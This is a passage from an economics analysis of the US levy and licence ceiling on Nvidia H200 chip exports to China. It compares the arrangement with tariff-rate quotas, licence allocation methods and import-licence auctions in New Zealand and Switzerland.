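| 75% | $50,000 | 100,000 | $3.75 billion | $0.25 billion |
| 80% | $55,000 | 50,000 | $2.2 billion | $0.05 billion |

The company sells fewer chips than the cap allows only if the levy exceeds 75%. Up to that rate, Chinese buyers pay the same price as without the levy, and the whole charge comes out of the company's profit.

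So a levy on Nvidia's capped sales mostly moves money from its shareholders to the Treasury. The company can deduct the duty as a cost, which reduces its corporate income tax. At the 21% federal rate, $1.25 billion of duty therefore raises a little under $1 billion net.

Even without a cap, the country as a whole gains nothing. In the uncapped example, the Treasury collects $2.14 billion, the company loses $2.17 billion and the buyers lose about $0.4 billion. The company was already charging the price that earned the most from foreign customers, so any levy that changes its behaviour lowers the combined income of the company and the Treasury. But in the competitive market described earlier, exporters earned only a normal profit with or without the 25% charge, so without a cap the foreign buyers paid all of it.

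### The bargain over the rate

With the invented numbers, all three rates in the testimony that Cameron reports (15%, 25% and 50%) would have put the same number of chips in China at the same price. The negotiation determined only how a $4 billion gain was divided. The government took 31% of that gain at the 25% rate, and would have taken 19% at 15% and 63% at 50%.

Either side could refuse a deal. Without a licence, the company sells nothing in China, so it should accept any rate that leaves it a profit, which here means any rate under about 83%. The government collects no money if there is no deal. Economic theory gives only a range of possible rates for this kind of bargain. The usual benchmark is an even split of the gain, which here would mean a rate of 40%.

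The benchmark depends on the seller's true cost, which may be well above what it pays the factory. If a chip made for China uses capacity that could have served an American customer, the profit lost on the American sale is part of the cost. If that brings the cost to $30,000, an even split would mean a rate of 20%. A 25% levy would still leave the cap filled, but a 50% levy would end sales, because the company would keep $25,000 on a chip that cost it $30,000. On these assumptions, the president's opening demand would have amounted to a ban, and Nvidia had good reason to call it too high. Outsiders can't tell which set of numbers is nearer the truth. The agreed rate would be an even split if the cost were $25,000, but it is also consistent with many other combinations of cost and bargaining power.

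A government that thought the sales harmful would also want compensation for the harm. If officials put the harm at $5,000 a chip, they would need a 10% levy to break even, and the levy for an even split at the lower cost would rise from 40% to 45%. Nothing in Huang's account suggests that either side made such a calculation.

The two sides could also bargain over the cap, and both would gain from raising it. Doubling it to 200,000 chips would lower the price to $40,000. With a 40% levy, the company would then keep $2.8 billion, slightly more than it keeps at 25% under the original cap, while the Treasury's income would rise from $1.25 billion to $3.2 billion. Chinese buyers would get twice as many chips and pay less for each. All three would be better off, and the only harm would be to the security aim that justified the cap.

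### AMD and Chinese-made chips

Krishna studied markets with a few sellers in a companion paper and reports that "similar results obtain". Licence revenue in such markets is often zero unless the quota is very restrictive. The fact that AMD also sells AI chips therefore doesn't justify auctioning licences to buyers.

Competition from AMD also does little to hold down Nvidia's price. The estimates in the CNAS analysis imply a ceiling for AMD's MI325X of less than 50,000 H200 equivalents, compared with 850,000 for the H200 itself. Once AMD reaches its ceiling, it can't take more of Nvidia's customers, however much Nvidia charges. Without ceilings, competition would matter more and would shift more of the levy onto buyers. In the invented market, a 25% levy raises the price by about $1,700 with one seller, $2,200 with two equal sellers who each decide how many chips to supply, and $3,300 with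 many sellers.

If Washington auctioned the export licences to the chip companies themselves, competition from AMD could raise the price considerably. Nvidia could win with a token offer if it were the only bidder. But if AMD could make enough chips to use every licence and would earn $15,000 on each, Nvidia would have to pay about that much per licence to outbid it. For 100,000 licences, that comes to about $1.5 billion, more than the 25% levy raises. The two companies would, however, have a strong incentive not to bid against each other.

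Chinese chips have more influence on what Nvidia can charge. Krishna notes that where local producers compete, the monopolist's demand curve should be read as the demand left after they have sold their output. If Chinese factories supplied 100,000 chips as good as the H200, the price under the American cap would fall from $50,000 to $40,000. Levies of 15%, 25% or 50% would still leave the cap filled, but the 25% levy would raise $1 billion instead of $1.25 billion.

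A high levy would be much more likely to stop sales if Chinese supply were unlimited. If buyers could get an equivalent chip at home for $18,000, Nvidia could charge no more than that. A 25% levy would leave it $13,500, enough to keep selling, but a 50% levy would leave $9,000, less than the chip costs to make. The highest rate a seller can bear equals its profit margin before the levy, as a share of the price, so a rate that allows sales while Chinese chips are scarce can end them once those chips are plentiful.

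How close China is to that point is disputed. On Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Colette Kress, then its finance chief, blamed missing Chinese orders partly on growing competition in China, and James argued in August 2026 that the H200 had arrived too late because Chinese-made chips had taken the market. But exporters asked to ship 3.4 million chips, and Beijing decided to let some in for companies that were short of them, which suggests that local supply was still well below demand.

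An American cap also helps the Chinese producers. Krishna studied a market in which a single producer in the importing country competes with imports from many small suppliers. When the two goods are substitutes, a quota lets the producer raise its price. This increases demand for the import, so licences have a positive price even when the quota equals what the country was already importing. If the two goods are used together, like printers and ink, licences stay worthless. The importing country is worse off in both cases. A dominant Chinese chipmaker would be in the same position as the American carmakers who raised their prices when Japan restrained its car exports.

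Krishna also assumes many small buyers, but Nvidia's customers in China are few and large. According to James, the US allows each company up to 100,000 units. After ByteDance and Tencent received their first chips, Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) mentioned only a few other companies that might soon get similar deliveries. A buyer that large can threaten to wait or to order from a Chinese supplier, and so keep some of the scarcity value that goes entirely to the seller in Krishna's model.

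Beijing limits H200 purchases, which might total fewer than 200,000, so China is in the position of the importing country in Krishna's analysis. If Beijing had auctioned its approvals, her result implies that Nvidia would have raised its price and the auction would have brought in little or no money. In the invented market, a Chinese limit of 50,000 chips pushes the price to $55,000, and Washington collects 25% of that, or $13,750 per chip.

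Nvidia's advantage as the seller depends on Beijing fixing a quota before Nvidia sets its price. But Beijing reviewed purchases company by company, so it could see the terms of a sale before deciding whether to let the chips in. The H200s that reportedly piled up in Hong Kong weaken the seller's position further. The 25% duty on them cannot be recovered once paid, and sending them to a third country would probably need new permission from Washington. Whoever owns them would do better to accept a low price than to keep them, which gives Beijing a reason to wait.

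## Tariff-rate quotas and licences shared out without an auction

Washington and Beijing both decide company by company who may trade H200s, and neither takes bids. Governments have long shared out scarce trade permissions this way, especially under tariff-rate quotas on farm goods. Many of those licences went to firms with high costs, and some went unused.

### Two duties on one good

Suppose cheese costs $4 a kilo on the world market. The importing country charges a duty of 10%, or 40 cents, on the first 80 million kilos each year and 75%, or $3, on the rest. Importers therefore need a price of $4.40 to cover their costs within the quota and $7 to cover them beyond it. Demand is P = A − Q/20, where Q is millions of kilos and A is the price the most eager buyer would pay. Three things can happen, depending on how strong demand is:

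| Demand | Imports | Price per kilo | Duty collected | Rent to licence holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (A = $8) | 72 million kilos, quota unfilled | $4.40 | $29 million | Nothing |
| Normal (A = $10) | 80 million kilos, quota exactly filled | $6.00 | $32 million | $128 million |
| Strong (A = $12) | 100 million kilos, 20 million at the high duty | $7.00 | $92 million | $208 million |

When demand is weak, licences are worthless and some go unused. When demand is normal, importing at the high duty is unprofitable, so the quota caps imports. When demand is strong, the price stops rising at $7, because anyone may import at the high duty. A licence then saves its holder $2.60 a kilo, the gap between the two duties, which is the most it can ever be worth.

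How a government can increase imports depends on demand. When demand is weak, it has to cut the low duty. When demand is normal, it has to enlarge the quota. When demand is strong, it has to cut the high duty, because a quota of 90 million kilos would leave the price and total cheese imports unchanged and only move $26 million from customs to the licence holders. Boughner, de Gorter and Sheldon (2000) compare these options in *The Economics of Two-Tier Tariff Rate Import Quotas*. They also trace waste to licences that holders cannot trade and to shares reserved for particular exporting countries, both common features of such quotas.

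### Queues, track records and state importers

The simplest way to share out a quota is first come, first served. Customs admits goods at the low duty until the quota is full. This costs little to run and favours importers with warehouses and ships ready at the start of the year. It can also use up the quota rent, because an importer who stands to gain $1.60 a kilo will spend up to that much to arrive early.

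First come, first served does little harm when a quota rarely fills. Castalia's *Quota allocation mechanisms* (2023) explains that Australia uses this method for quotas that usually have room, a "high-fill trigger" for those likely to come close to the limit, and past exports for those that fill every year. Castalia, a consultancy, wrote the review for the New Zealand Meat Board, which divides up New Zealand's quotas for selling meat to the United States, the European Union and Britain.

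Allocation by track record gives each firm a share based on what it produced or traded in earlier years. This benefits established firms, which may even trade at a loss for a year to protect the next year's share. Newcomers have to buy licences, where the rules allow it, or go without. Castalia warned that such systems can favour higher-cost firms that were there first. It listed three remedies: letting firms trade their quota, penalising those that leave it unused, and keeping a reserve for new entrants.

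Even so, Castalia recommended that the board base shares on a mix of production and export history. The board's quotas had gone partly unfilled for about ten years because exporters had found good prices in other markets, and the method of sharing hardly matters when there is enough quota for everyone. Castalia thought an auction might serve the industry better, but only if demand for quota were consistently high.

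Under state trading, a government agency or a state-backed company does the importing and keeps the difference between the foreign and the domestic price, so the rent stays in public hands, at least in principle. But an agency that also looks after local farmers has a reason to leave part of the quota unused, since more imports would lower the price those farmers get. Castalia ruled out both a state trader and licences on request for New Zealand.

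### Why firms ask for more than they want

When licences are issued on request, each firm states how much it wants, and if the total exceeds the quota, officials cut every request by the same proportion. This looks fairer than allocating licences by queue or track record. In *The Economics of Administering Import Quotas with Licenses-on-Demand in Agriculture*, Hranaiova, de Gorter and Falk (2006) worked out what firms would request under this rule in a Nash equilibrium, where no firm could do better by changing only its own request.

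In a hypothetical case, there are 100 licences and two importers. At the going price, the low-cost importer would like 80 and the high-cost importer 40, and neither may ask for more than 100.

1. If both ask honestly, requests total 120. Officials scale them down, and the low-cost importer gets 67 licences and the high-cost importer 33.
2. Both are short, so both have a reason to inflate their requests. The low-cost importer asks for 100, the most the rules allow.
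3. The high-cost importer asks for 67, which officials cut to exactly the 40 it wanted all along.
4. The low-cost importer ends up with 60 and can do nothing about it.

Over-asking has moved seven licences to the high-cost importer, which earns nothing on its last one, while the low-cost importer could have made money on 20 more. If the two could trade licences, the low-cost importer would buy some from the high-cost one.

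Hranaiova and colleagues also found that licences go to high-cost firms, that over-asking makes this worse, and that the waste grows if firms pay no penalty for unused licences. A larger quota leads high-cost firms to ask for less. In the example, raising the quota to 110 licences cuts the high-cost importer's request from 67 to 63. When a new firm enters, every existing firm asks for more, or for the whole quota. If a second high-cost importer joins the example, all three firms ask for 100 licences and each gets 33. Their requests total 300, although together they want only 160.

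Hranaiova and colleagues also considered limits per firm. In the original example, a limit of 50 licences each would stop the inflated requests. But the low-cost importer would take 50 and the high-cost one 40, so ten licences would go unused even though the low-cost importer wanted more. An earlier World Bank working paper on the same model, *The economics of administering import quotas with licenses-on-demand* (2003), finds that when licence requests are free, a cut in the low duty may even leave more of the quota unfilled.

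### Chinese clothing quotas

These models predict waste but don't measure it. The best measurement comes from China's clothing exports under the Multi-Fibre Arrangement, which ended on 1 January 2005. The mainland government handed out export licences and, unlike Hong Kong's, banned trading them.

Officially, a firm's share depended on how much of its quota it had exported the year before, but favouritism was common, particularly in the 1980s. Firms run by people linked to the People's Liberation Army received quota in return for political support, and got more after the army backed the government in the Tiananmen crisis of 1989. A black market developed, and some quota went unused because firms that could not fill it had no legal way to sell it.

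Khandelwal, Schott and Wei (2013), in *Trade Liberalization and Embedded Institutional Reform*, used customs records of individual Chinese exporters to find out what this cost. The United States, Canada and the European Union had not all limited the same goods. Exporters needed a licence to sell men's cotton pyjamas in the United States and Canada, for example, but not in the European Union. They compared a product's export growth in markets that dropped a quota with its growth in markets that had never had one. Anything that affected Chinese pyjama makers generally, such as privatisation, would show up in both.

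They then asked what would have happened if China had auctioned the licences. Only productive firms could have afforded them, so the existing exporters would have been the efficient firms. A $2 licence fee adds 40% to the cost of a $5 shirt but only 10% to that of a $20 shirt, so the cheapest established exporters should have grown fastest once the fee disappeared. The newcomers should have been less productive firms with higher prices.

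Instead, new exporters drove the growth, and they charged much less than the firms that dropped out. Prices in the markets that had been under quota fell by 17 percentage points relative to the others, and firms entering and leaving accounted for 68% of that fall. The newcomers were mostly private companies, and they took business from state-owned ones. Among the established exporters, those with the largest market shares under the quota lost the most share.

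Ending the quotas therefore removed both the limit on exports and the officials' choice of who could export. Khandelwal and colleagues simulated a switch from political allocation to an auction, and then from an auction to free trade. They attributed 71% of the productivity gain to ending bad allocation and 29% to ending the quota itself. They estimated that an auction alone would have raised the industry's productivity by 15 percentage points.

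The direction of this result is more certain than the 71% figure. The researchers could not measure these firms' productivity directly, so they inferred it from prices and checked for differences in quality. They also did not know the government's rule for awarding quota, so they built a rough political one and tuned it to match how much of the change came from new firms. They acknowledged that the government may have had other aims, such as spreading jobs across regions, in which case it gave up productivity to pursue them.

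In a summary for VoxEU, a site where economists explain their research, the three presented their study as a case in which corrupt officials made a trade barrier more costly. Some economists had thought that corruption might instead soften a barrier, for instance when a customs officer takes a bribe and lets goods through. Using a model of import distributors with fixed costs and limited capacity, Krishna and Tan reached the related conclusion that who receives the licences affects the market itself as well as the division of the rent.

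### What BIS approved

The January 2026 rule did not divide its ceiling among buyers. The licence files that the House Foreign Affairs Committee published on 19 November 2026 give the first detailed picture of how BIS divided it. Exporters applied to sell 3,444,160 chips, and BIS granted 21 approvals covering 879,868 of them, or about 26%. Many of these approvals were for exactly 75,000 chips.

The committee named four of the buyers as being on the Pentagon's 2026 list of companies it alleges have ties to the Chinese military:

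| Buyer | Main business | Chips approved | Share of all approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent and its subsidiaries | Messaging, games, cloud computing | 150,000 | 17% |
| Alibaba | Online shopping, cloud computing | 75,000 | 9% |
| Baidu | Internet search | 43,000 | 5% |
| BYD | Electric cars | 4,000 | Under 1% |
| All other buyers | Various | About 608,000 | 69% |

The four together account for 31% of the approved chips. Some buyers joined the list only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The files stop in May, so they omit later approvals such as ZTE's. BIS cleared ZTE, a telecoms equipment maker, in July, as Ferreira (2026) reported in *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200*.

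The figure of 75,000 probably recurs because BIS limited how many chips each buyer could get. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reported that in March officials were considering a limit of 75,000 H200s for each Chinese company, with AMD's MI325X counting towards it. If BIS had instead cut every request by the same proportion, the approvals would be scattered across many different numbers. Tencent's total is exactly twice the limit, perhaps because BIS applied it to each subsidiary or to each application. James's later figure of up to 100,000 a company suggests that officials may also have raised the limit.

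AMD's share is harder to explain. Cameron's figure of nearly 580,000 H200s leaves about 300,000 approved chips of other kinds, far more than the ceiling the CNAS estimates imply for AMD's MI325X. AMD may have sold many more MI325Xs in the United States than CNAS assumed, or the 300,000 may include other models. BIS may also have gone above its own ceiling.

Commentators disagreed about what the approval rate meant. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, said the agency seemed to have approved licences "with little scrutiny". Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, thought that approving about one chip in four showed there was a real process. The rate can't show who was right, because it depends on how much applicants inflated their requests. In the example with three importers, officials grant only a third of what firms request but meet 63% of what they actually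 want.

Exporters had good reason to request too many chips. The 25% duty is owed only when a chip enters the United States, and a company that obtains a licence does not have to use it. An exporter that expects officials to cut its request loses little by asking for more than it wants. Nvidia and AMD may also both have applied to supply the same customer, who would have bought from only one of them. Applications also list a quantity, but demand depends on the price. Tencent might want 150,000 chips at $25,000 each but far fewer at $50,000.

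The requests could also understate what some buyers wanted. A Chinese company that expected a refusal had no reason to look for an exporter willing to apply, and once exporters knew of a limit per buyer, they had no reason to request more than it allowed.

Other figures are a better guide to demand, though all are rough. Alibaba and ByteDance each told Nvidia privately that they wanted more than 150,000 chips, according to a fuller version of the Bloomberg story in The Edge Singapore. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) reported that the 200,000 H200s Beijing considered admitting in July were less than half of what Chinese companies had asked it for. That puts requests to Beijing above 400,000, compared with the 3.4 million that exporters requested from Washington. The Chinese figure could be too low, since a company that asks Beijing for American chips admits that it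 is not relying on Chinese ones. Demand at Nvidia's prices probably lay between the two totals, but that range is too wide for officials to judge how scarce the chips were.

### A tariff-rate quota for chips

The H200 arrangement already resembles a tariff-rate quota. Chips up to the ceiling face a 25% duty, and chips beyond it face a presumption of denial, which works like an infinite duty unless officials make an exception. Under a true tariff-rate quota, anyone could ship chips beyond the ceiling by paying a higher charge.

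The table uses the invented market with a single seller to show what might happen if the first 100,000 chips are charged 25%. It compares three rules for chips beyond that number, first at the original demand and then after every buyer becomes willing to pay $10,000 more.

| Charge beyond 100,000 chips | Chips sold | Treasury collects | Chips sold if demand rises | Treasury collects if demand rises |
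|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further sales allowed | 100,000 | $1.25 billion | 100,000 | $1.5 billion |
| 65% | 100,000 | $1.25 billion | 150,000 | $3.2 billion |
| 50% | 175,000 | $2.7 billion | 225,000 | $4.2 billion |

At the original demand, a 65% charge is just enough to stop extra sales. One more chip sold at $50,000 brings the company $17,500 after the charge. That only covers the $10,000 cost of making it and the $7,500 the company loses, after the charge, because the extra sale slightly lowers the price of the other 100,000 chips. When demand rises, though, the company sells 50,000 more chips at the same rate. Officials would have to forecast Chinese demand to set a rate that kept sales at 100,000, and the inflated requests in the licence files would be a poor guide.

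A high duty on imports above the quota suits cheese because the government can tolerate extra imports and mainly wants them to cost more. If a ceiling on chips reflects how much computing power a rival can safely have, the first chip above it does as much damage whether the duty is 65% or 25%. The Treasury would also earn more than twice as much from that chip as from one within the ceiling.

The first tier would be large. The CNAS ceiling is about 900,000 H200 equivalents, while all the computing power OpenAI had in October 2025 was equivalent to 1.1 million, according to the forum post *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*. None of the usual ways of dividing the tier looks promising. Under first come, first served, the buyers best prepared to take delivery would have won, and most of the tier could have gone within weeks, since Nvidia reportedly held 700,000 H200s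 in stock in January 2026. Allocation by past purchases would favour the largest technology companies, which bought the most before the controls tightened. Cutting all requests by the same percentage would reward the buyers who exaggerated most.

A limit per buyer, which BIS seems to have used, avoids that contest but has the same fault as the example with a limit of 50 licences. The companies that want the most chips get no more than those that want far fewer, and part of the ceiling may go unused. It also gives a large group a reason to apply through several subsidiaries.

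Whether this waste matters depends on whose interests one considers. In the clothing study, China allocated its own quota badly and its own industry suffered. When Washington allocates chips badly among Chinese companies, the loss falls on China's AI industry, and a government trying to slow that industry might welcome it. The loss would shrink if buyers could trade computing power among themselves, as clothing firms once traded quota on the black market. A company with spare chips can rent them to one that is short, and the American conditions on remote users limit such rentals only as far as BIS can check compliance.

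Beijing has a stronger case than Washington for choosing which companies get licences. *Quota Licenses for Imported Capital Equipment* (1997) examines import limits on machinery where officials give a few chosen manufacturers licences that they cannot resell. For a given quota, this can increase domestic output of both the machinery and the goods made with it. The country usually does worse than it would with tradable licences, because it gives up some of the rent. But it can do better if foreigners would have taken the rent anyway, or if the domestic industry's costs fall as it grows. AI chips are also capital equipment. Nvidia is well placed to take any rent on the American chips that China admits, and Beijing hopes that its own chipmakers will cut their costs and improve as they grow.

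## What licence auctions did in New Zealand, Switzerland and elsewhere

Few governments auction trade licences. In 2000, only 42 of the world's 1,379 tariff-rate quotas were auctioned. Joerin and Lengwiler (2004), in *Learning from Financial Markets*, suggest this is partly because firms that already hold quota resist having to pay for it. New Zealand auctioned licences for a decade and published the bids, so economists can compare what bidders paid with what the licences were worth.

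### How New Zealand sold import licences

From 1981 to 1991 the New Zealand government auctioned the right to import goods in more than 400 narrow categories, including underwater spear guns and meat offal. *Tariffying auctions* (McAfee, Takacs and Vincent, 1999) describes the procedure. Once or twice a year officials announced how many licences they would sell in each category and gave bidders up to two months to send in sealed bids. Most licences covered imports worth NZ$2,000, and a bidder could ask for several licences at different prices. Officials filled the bids from highest to lowest until the licences ran out. Each winner paid its own bid and could then use the licence or sell it.

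The New Zealand government wanted information as well as money. It planned to replace its quotas with tariffs but did not know what rates would give the same protection. Officials never set a tariff from the bids, but they did use the bids to decide which quotas to scrap first. Under *Import Licence Tenders*, a late 1985 notice in the New Zealand Gazette, the government's official journal, a product would move to "licence on demand" the following July if its winning bids averaged 7.5% of import value or less over two rounds. Any importer who asked for a licence would then get one.

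That rule gave local manufacturers a reason to bid for licences they did not want. McAfee and colleagues point out that a producer could keep its protection by pushing up the average price. A bidder could also push up the average and then never pay, so officials planned to recalculate the averages after the final payment date.

The government also enlarged the quotas. In the first general round, in November 1984, it offered licences equal to 10% of the value of domestic production, less the imports it already allowed. A year later it raised the figure to 15%. McAfee and colleagues collected results for 219 auctions held between 1987 and 1990:

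| Year | Auctions | Licences offered per auction | Average winning bid, as a share of import value | Average lowest winning bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 80 | 598 | 16.8% | 13.3% |
| 1988 | 82 | 803 | 14.1% | 9.9% |
| 1989 | 33 | 1,103 | 25.6% | 18.4% |
| 1990 | 24 | 1,488 | 20.3% | 12.6% |

Over the four years, winning bids averaged 17.5% of import value, or NZ$350 for a licence to import NZ$2,000 of goods, but they varied widely. In 1989 the lowest winning bid was 76% in one auction and zero in another. Prices stayed up even though the government kept offering more licences, probably because it had already stopped requiring licences for the goods that attracted low bids.

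### What the licences resold for

The researchers asked whether these prices revealed the tariff equivalent, the duty that would have let in the same quantity of imports. Suppose the government offers 600 licences, and a licence is worth 20% of import value to the 600th most eager importer and 19% to the next. Any duty between 19% and 20% would admit the same 600 importers.

When winners pay what they bid, bidders offer less than a licence is worth to them, because bidding its full value would leave no profit. In the researchers' model, the average winning bid is therefore no higher than the tariff equivalent. If bidders have a good idea of what a licence will be worth to them, the average excluding the lowest winning bid should be at least as high as the tariff equivalent. In New Zealand the two averages were 17.5% and 18.8%, so on this reasoning the auctions had narrowed the tariff equivalent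 to a range of about one percentage point.

The researchers used resale prices as a check. New Zealand had no formal market in licences, but Mertz and Associates, an Auckland customs agency that mainly served clothing importers, kept handwritten records of 1,447 trades between October 1987 and September 1991. The trades took place about 200 days after the auction on average. The researchers discounted the prices to the auction date at 10.5% a year and expected them to lie between the two averages.

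In the auctions for which Mertz had records, licences resold at 33% of import value, while the winning bids, excluding the lowest, averaged 26%. Both figures are well above 17.5% because Mertz dealt mostly in clothing. The resale price was higher than the auction price in each of the four years, by 3 to 10 percentage points. The average gap was about NZ$140 on a NZ$2,000 licence. If the resale price was the true value, the government collected roughly four fifths of the rent and the bidders kept the rest.

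McAfee and colleagues went through several possible explanations:

- **Bidding for several licences at once.** A firm that wants many licences has a reason to bid low on some of them, and some firms did pay different prices for identical licences. But the gap was not consistently larger in auctions where bids varied more in size or where firms submitted more of them.
- **The winner's curse.** When nobody knows what a licence will fetch later, the winner tends to be whoever overestimated it most, so careful bidders offer less. In a simple model this could produce a gap of more than 20% only with three bidders or fewer. The New Zealand auctions with resale records averaged between 44 and 110 bidders, depending on the year.
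- **Costs of trading.** A broker's expenses could push the recorded price either up or down, depending on whether the records show what Mertz paid or what it charged.
- **Brokers with market power.** Brokers may have bought licences on speculation and charged a high price when an importer needed one urgently.

The researchers leaned towards the last explanation. The gap was smaller in auctions where Mertz resold a larger share of the licences. In women's and girls' windjackets, the category where it resold by far the most, the resale price was about nine points below the auction price. The researchers admitted that a puzzle remained, since almost anybody could have entered the auction and bought more cheaply.

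A later model supports the idea that brokers distorted the resale price. *Quota Brokers* (Imai, Krishna and colleagues, 2004) simulates a single broker who buys licences from importers with too many and sells them to importers with too few. Importers rarely find each other, so the broker can buy below the competitive price and sell above it. The gap widens as importers differ more in how much they value a licence. If Mertz's records show mainly selling prices, 33% overstates what the licences were worth, and the government collected more than four fifths of their value. If they show mainly buying prices, it collected less.

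McAfee and colleagues concluded that the auction price is a useful lower bound on the tariff equivalent, and that a reliable upper bound is hard to find. Even a lower bound would have given Washington a firmer basis for the H200 charge than haggling did. But New Zealand's bound came from auctions with dozens of bidders, for goods available from many foreign suppliers. When only one company supplies a good, the licence price may be zero no matter how scarce the good is.

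### Bids that nobody paid

In New Zealand's early auction rounds, many winners never paid. The government required no deposit, so a bidder could offer a high price, watch the market for a few months and default if the licence turned out to be worth less. Bidders had a free option, and their defaults left the government with licences to resell.

The new rules of late 1985 required winners to pay 10% of what they owed within 14 days, by bank cheque or cash, and the balance within three months. A winner who walked away from a typical bid of NZ$350 now lost NZ$35 and could not bid again for two years. According to the New Zealand Gazette's *Import Licence Tendering*, a November 1985 guide for bidders, officials offered unpaid licences first to losing bidders and then sold any that remained, on request, at the average winning price.

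The ban probably had little effect, because McAfee and colleagues found that officials did not enforce it. They credit the security deposits that the government imposed in 1986, after a substantial number of defaults, with stopping the defaults. They left the earlier years out of their data because of those defaults. The government later required larger deposits and demanded them sooner. By early 1988 a bidder for car licences had to attach a bank cheque for the deposit to every bid, according to the New Zealand Gazette's *Import Licence Tendering Notices*. In one of the last rounds, in March 1991, the deposit was 25% of the bid, and a winner who failed to pay the rest lost both the deposit and the licence (the New Zealand Gazette's *Import Licensing Determinations*).

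Deposits can have drawbacks. Australia also auctioned import licences in the 1980s, to work out what tariffs should replace its quotas, and it required a deposit to discourage frivolous bids. Bidders lose the interest on their deposits while the government holds the money. *Do security deposit rates matter*, a study based on an Australian licence dealer's records, found that the deposits may also have made the resale market work less well. A deposit that keeps out speculators may therefore hinder the trading that corrects a poor first allocation.

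BIS takes no deposit when it grants a chip licence, so exporters, like New Zealand's early bidders, lose little by asking for too much. If BIS had required a deposit of a tenth of the expected duty, an exporter approved for 75,000 chips with a declared value of $20,000 each would have had to pay $37.5 million within two weeks of approval. That would have discouraged inflated requests. But exporters would have borne the risk that Beijing might refuse the chips, and they might have demanded refunds if it did. New Zealand refunded deposits on winning bids only in exceptional circumstances.

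New Zealand also penalised firms that did not use the licences they bought. A winning bidder could buy half the original amount for the following year at the same rate, without bidding, but only if it had used at least 75% of its licence. Firms that had bought their licences from somebody else did not qualify.

### Wine, ham and meat in Switzerland

Switzerland allocated the same wine quota in three different ways within a few years. Until 1996 the government divided white wine imports by historical shares, which dated back to the 1930s and which the holders had come to regard as their right. In January 1996 it switched to first come, first served, and a few large firms with lorries ready used up the year's quota in the first week. They brought in cheap wine because speed mattered more than quality. Overseas suppliers lost out because their wine took longer to arrive.

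The government then turned to auctions, open to any firm or person resident in Switzerland. In 1997 it sold the right to import 160,000 hectolitres at an average bid of 89 francs a hectolitre, with the lowest accepted bid at 51 francs. In 2000 it sold 190,000 hectolitres at an average of 33 francs, with a lowest bid of 18. After the price fell this far, the government merged the white wine quota into a larger one for all wines, which importers did not fill, and went back to first come, first served.

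Joerin and Lengwiler credit the auctions with breaking up a cartel and making the reform acceptable to the public. For the first time, consumers could see how much the import limit was worth to the holders of import rights. The quota grew by only 19% while the average bid fell by 63%, so the larger quota cannot explain the whole fall. Swiss drinkers were also buying less but better wine. Even so, the auction prices let officials see when the limit had nearly stopped mattering, which neither of the earlier systems had done.

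The 1999 auction for Parma ham had a less dramatic result. The government let each bidder submit three combinations of price and quantity and limited each bidder to 15% of the quota, so there had to be at least seven winners. Every winner paid the same cut-off price, 632 francs per 100 kilos. Established importers generally outbid the retailers who wanted to start importing, because they knew how to buy the ham in Italy. Joerin and Lengwiler argue that the retailers still mattered, since the threat of losing quota to them kept the importers from bidding less. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the bids what the importers would have offered without rivals.

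Swiss meat was a much harder case. The trade body Proviande, whose members included farmers, butchers and importers, recommended how much meat to import, and the ministry usually agreed. Proviande then shared out the quota in proportion to what each firm bought from Swiss farmers. In 1998 six firms imported beef loins, and the four largest handled 98% of them. Two organisations imported all the veal and pork. By comparison, about 500 firms imported white wine, and the four largest handled 17% of it.

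An auction with so few bidders can fail even if nobody breaks a rule. Suppose two companies bid for 100 licences, each worth $20,000 to either company, and every winner pays the lowest accepted bid.

1. Each company offers $20,000 for 49 licences and only $1,000 for one more.
2. The government fills all 100 bids. The lowest is $1,000, so that becomes the price of every licence, and the government collects $100,000 for rights worth $2 million.
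3. A company that wanted many more than 50 would have to outbid its rival's offers of $20,000. It would then pay that price for every licence it bought, so it leaves things as they are.

One remedy is to make winners pay their own bids, as New Zealand did, because they would then have to pay the high offers they make in the first step. This works better in theory, but in laboratory experiments with students and professional bond traders it raised less than charging every winner the same price. Studies of government bond auctions have reached different conclusions about which method raises more.

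Joerin and Lengwiler preferred another remedy, in which the seller decides how much to sell after seeing the bids. The Swiss Treasury sells bonds this way. In the example, the government would set the price at $20,000, sell 98 licences and collect $1.96 million. Low offers for the last few licences would no longer bring down the price of the rest. Two banks usually buy between two thirds and three quarters of each Swiss bond issue, yet a study that Lengwiler co-wrote found no sign that bidders made excessive profits. Researchers found the same in Finland, where only five to ten dealers could bid. In 2004 the Swiss government was still debating whether to adopt the method for meat.

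An auction of export licences among chipmakers would look more like the Swiss veal market than the wine market, since Nvidia and AMD would be the main bidders and each would know roughly what the other wanted. The Treasury's method of adjusting the quantity to the bids would suit Washington in one respect. The Swiss ministry has promised its trading partners a minimum level of meat imports, which limits how far it can cut the quantity for long, but the United States has made no such promise about chips for China and would lose only revenue by withholding licences. However, Joerin and Lengwiler also wanted the ministry to sell more when bids were high, to keep meat prices steady. Under an export control, that would send the most chips to China just when Chinese companies wanted them most, so Washington would have to set a ceiling and adjust the quantity only downwards from it.

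A large bidder can also buy most or all of what is auctioned. In May 1991 the American bank Salomon Brothers gained control of 94% of an issue of two-year US Treasury notes, then charged high prices to traders who had promised to deliver notes they did not yet own. A bidder for import licences could similarly buy them all and leave some unused to raise the price of the goods. This is a serious flaw if the government wants to protect consumers, but it does not undermine the main purpose of a policy meant to limit a rival's computing power, though it may still distort who gets the chips.

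### Who was allowed to bid

New Zealand's officials made some effort to keep out frivolous bidders but almost none to check who the others were. McAfee and colleagues report that any resident firm or person could take part, and that one man bid successfully in his dog's name. Even in the 1988 car round, which covered imports worth about NZ$200 million, bidders who were not on the official register could mark a box on the form, and officials would register them when opening the bids.

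The separate tenders for Australian goods had stricter rules. The New Zealand Gazette's *ANZCERT Trade Agreement Guidelines* (1984) restricted bidding to businesses that had actively traded, and excluded clubs, charities and firms that had left earlier licences largely unused without a good commercial reason. Some manufacturers received licences without bidding, and a company with a shareholding connection of more than 25% to one of them could not bid in the same category. Bidders also had to sign an undertaking that they were not acting for anyone else, according to the New Zealand Gazette's *ANZCERT Tender Results*.

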